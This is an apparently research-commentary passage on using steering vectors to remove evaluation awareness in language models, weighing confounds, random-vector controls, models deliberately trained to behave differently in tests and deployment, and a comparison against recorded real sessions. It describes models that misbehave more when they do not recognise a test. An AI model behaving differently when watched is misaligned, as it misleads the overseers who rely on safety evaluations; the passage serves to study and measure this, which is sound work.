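If subtracting a test-awareness vector makes a model misbehave more, the model may be behaving as it would in ordinary use. But the subtraction may also have disrupted the model more generally. If the only change is in how much the model talks about being tested, the subtraction may have suppressed those statements without removing the awareness.

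Random vectors matched the 11-point change in Llama, so general disturbance can explain it. In Sonnet 4.5, the chosen features had a larger effect than random ones, which is evidence against that explanation. But this comparison shows only that the direction matters, not what it represents. The Sonnet 4.5 feature for fake or suspicious content promotes words such as "fraud", so subtracting it could make the model less suspicious of everything, including a user who is planning a fraud. The model would then cooperate with more misuse whether or not it recognised a test, and a random vector wouldn't have this effect.

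Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors may combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this is less likely because the contrast prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. This argument is reasonable for the sentence about a fictional scenario, but weaker for the suspicion feature and the later vector about agents that behave differently when observed. Anthropic also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempted misuse. In that case, the model would also ask this in ordinary use, and subtracting the vector would make it look less safe than it is.

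Steering reduced talk of being tested far more consistently than it changed behaviour, which suggests that it mainly suppresses the talk rather than the awareness. But a model that had never relied on awareness to behave well would show the same pattern, so unchanged behaviour alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

Steering might itself reveal to a model that it is being tested. In experiments on Gemma-3-27B, researchers told the model that they might have injected a concept, then began its answer for it with a claim that it had detected one. The model could name garlic at almost every setting that visibly affected its writing, but it never named silk, even at the one setting that had a clear effect. The researchers had prompted the model to look for an intervention, so these results only hint at what might happen in a safety test.

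Separate data can show that a vector tracks particular phrases, as it did at layer 24, or that a layer scored best by chance. It can't show that a vector represents the model's recognition of a test, because the labels describe the prompts rather than what the model recognized. A prompt written to look like ordinary use is still part of an experiment, and the model may recognize it as a test.

Researchers can test steering on a model whose deployment behaviour they already know. They have trained models to act differently in tests and in deployment, then used steering to bring out the deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally trigger the test behaviour. This shows that the method can work, but it may work less well when the difference arose by accident in ordinary training and nobody knows what the deployment behaviour looks like.

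Another way is to apply the same vector to recordings of real use. Let $m$ be the rate of misbehaviour, and compare how much steering changes it in tests and in real sessions:

$$D = \left(m_{\text{test}}^{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{test}}\right) - \left(m_{\text{real}}^{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{real}}\right)$$

If the vector only removes recognition of a test, it should change behaviour little in real sessions, where there is no test to recognise. Suppose, with invented figures, that steering raises misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent in tests and from 2 to 7 per cent in real sessions. Then $D$ is 3 percentage points, and the other 5 points are due to a general loss of caution. This attribution is valid only if the loss is equally large in both settings, so the real sessions should contain similar temptations.

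Recorded sessions suit this comparison because the model receives exactly the text it would have received in real use. Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions with Mythos Preview and found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven.
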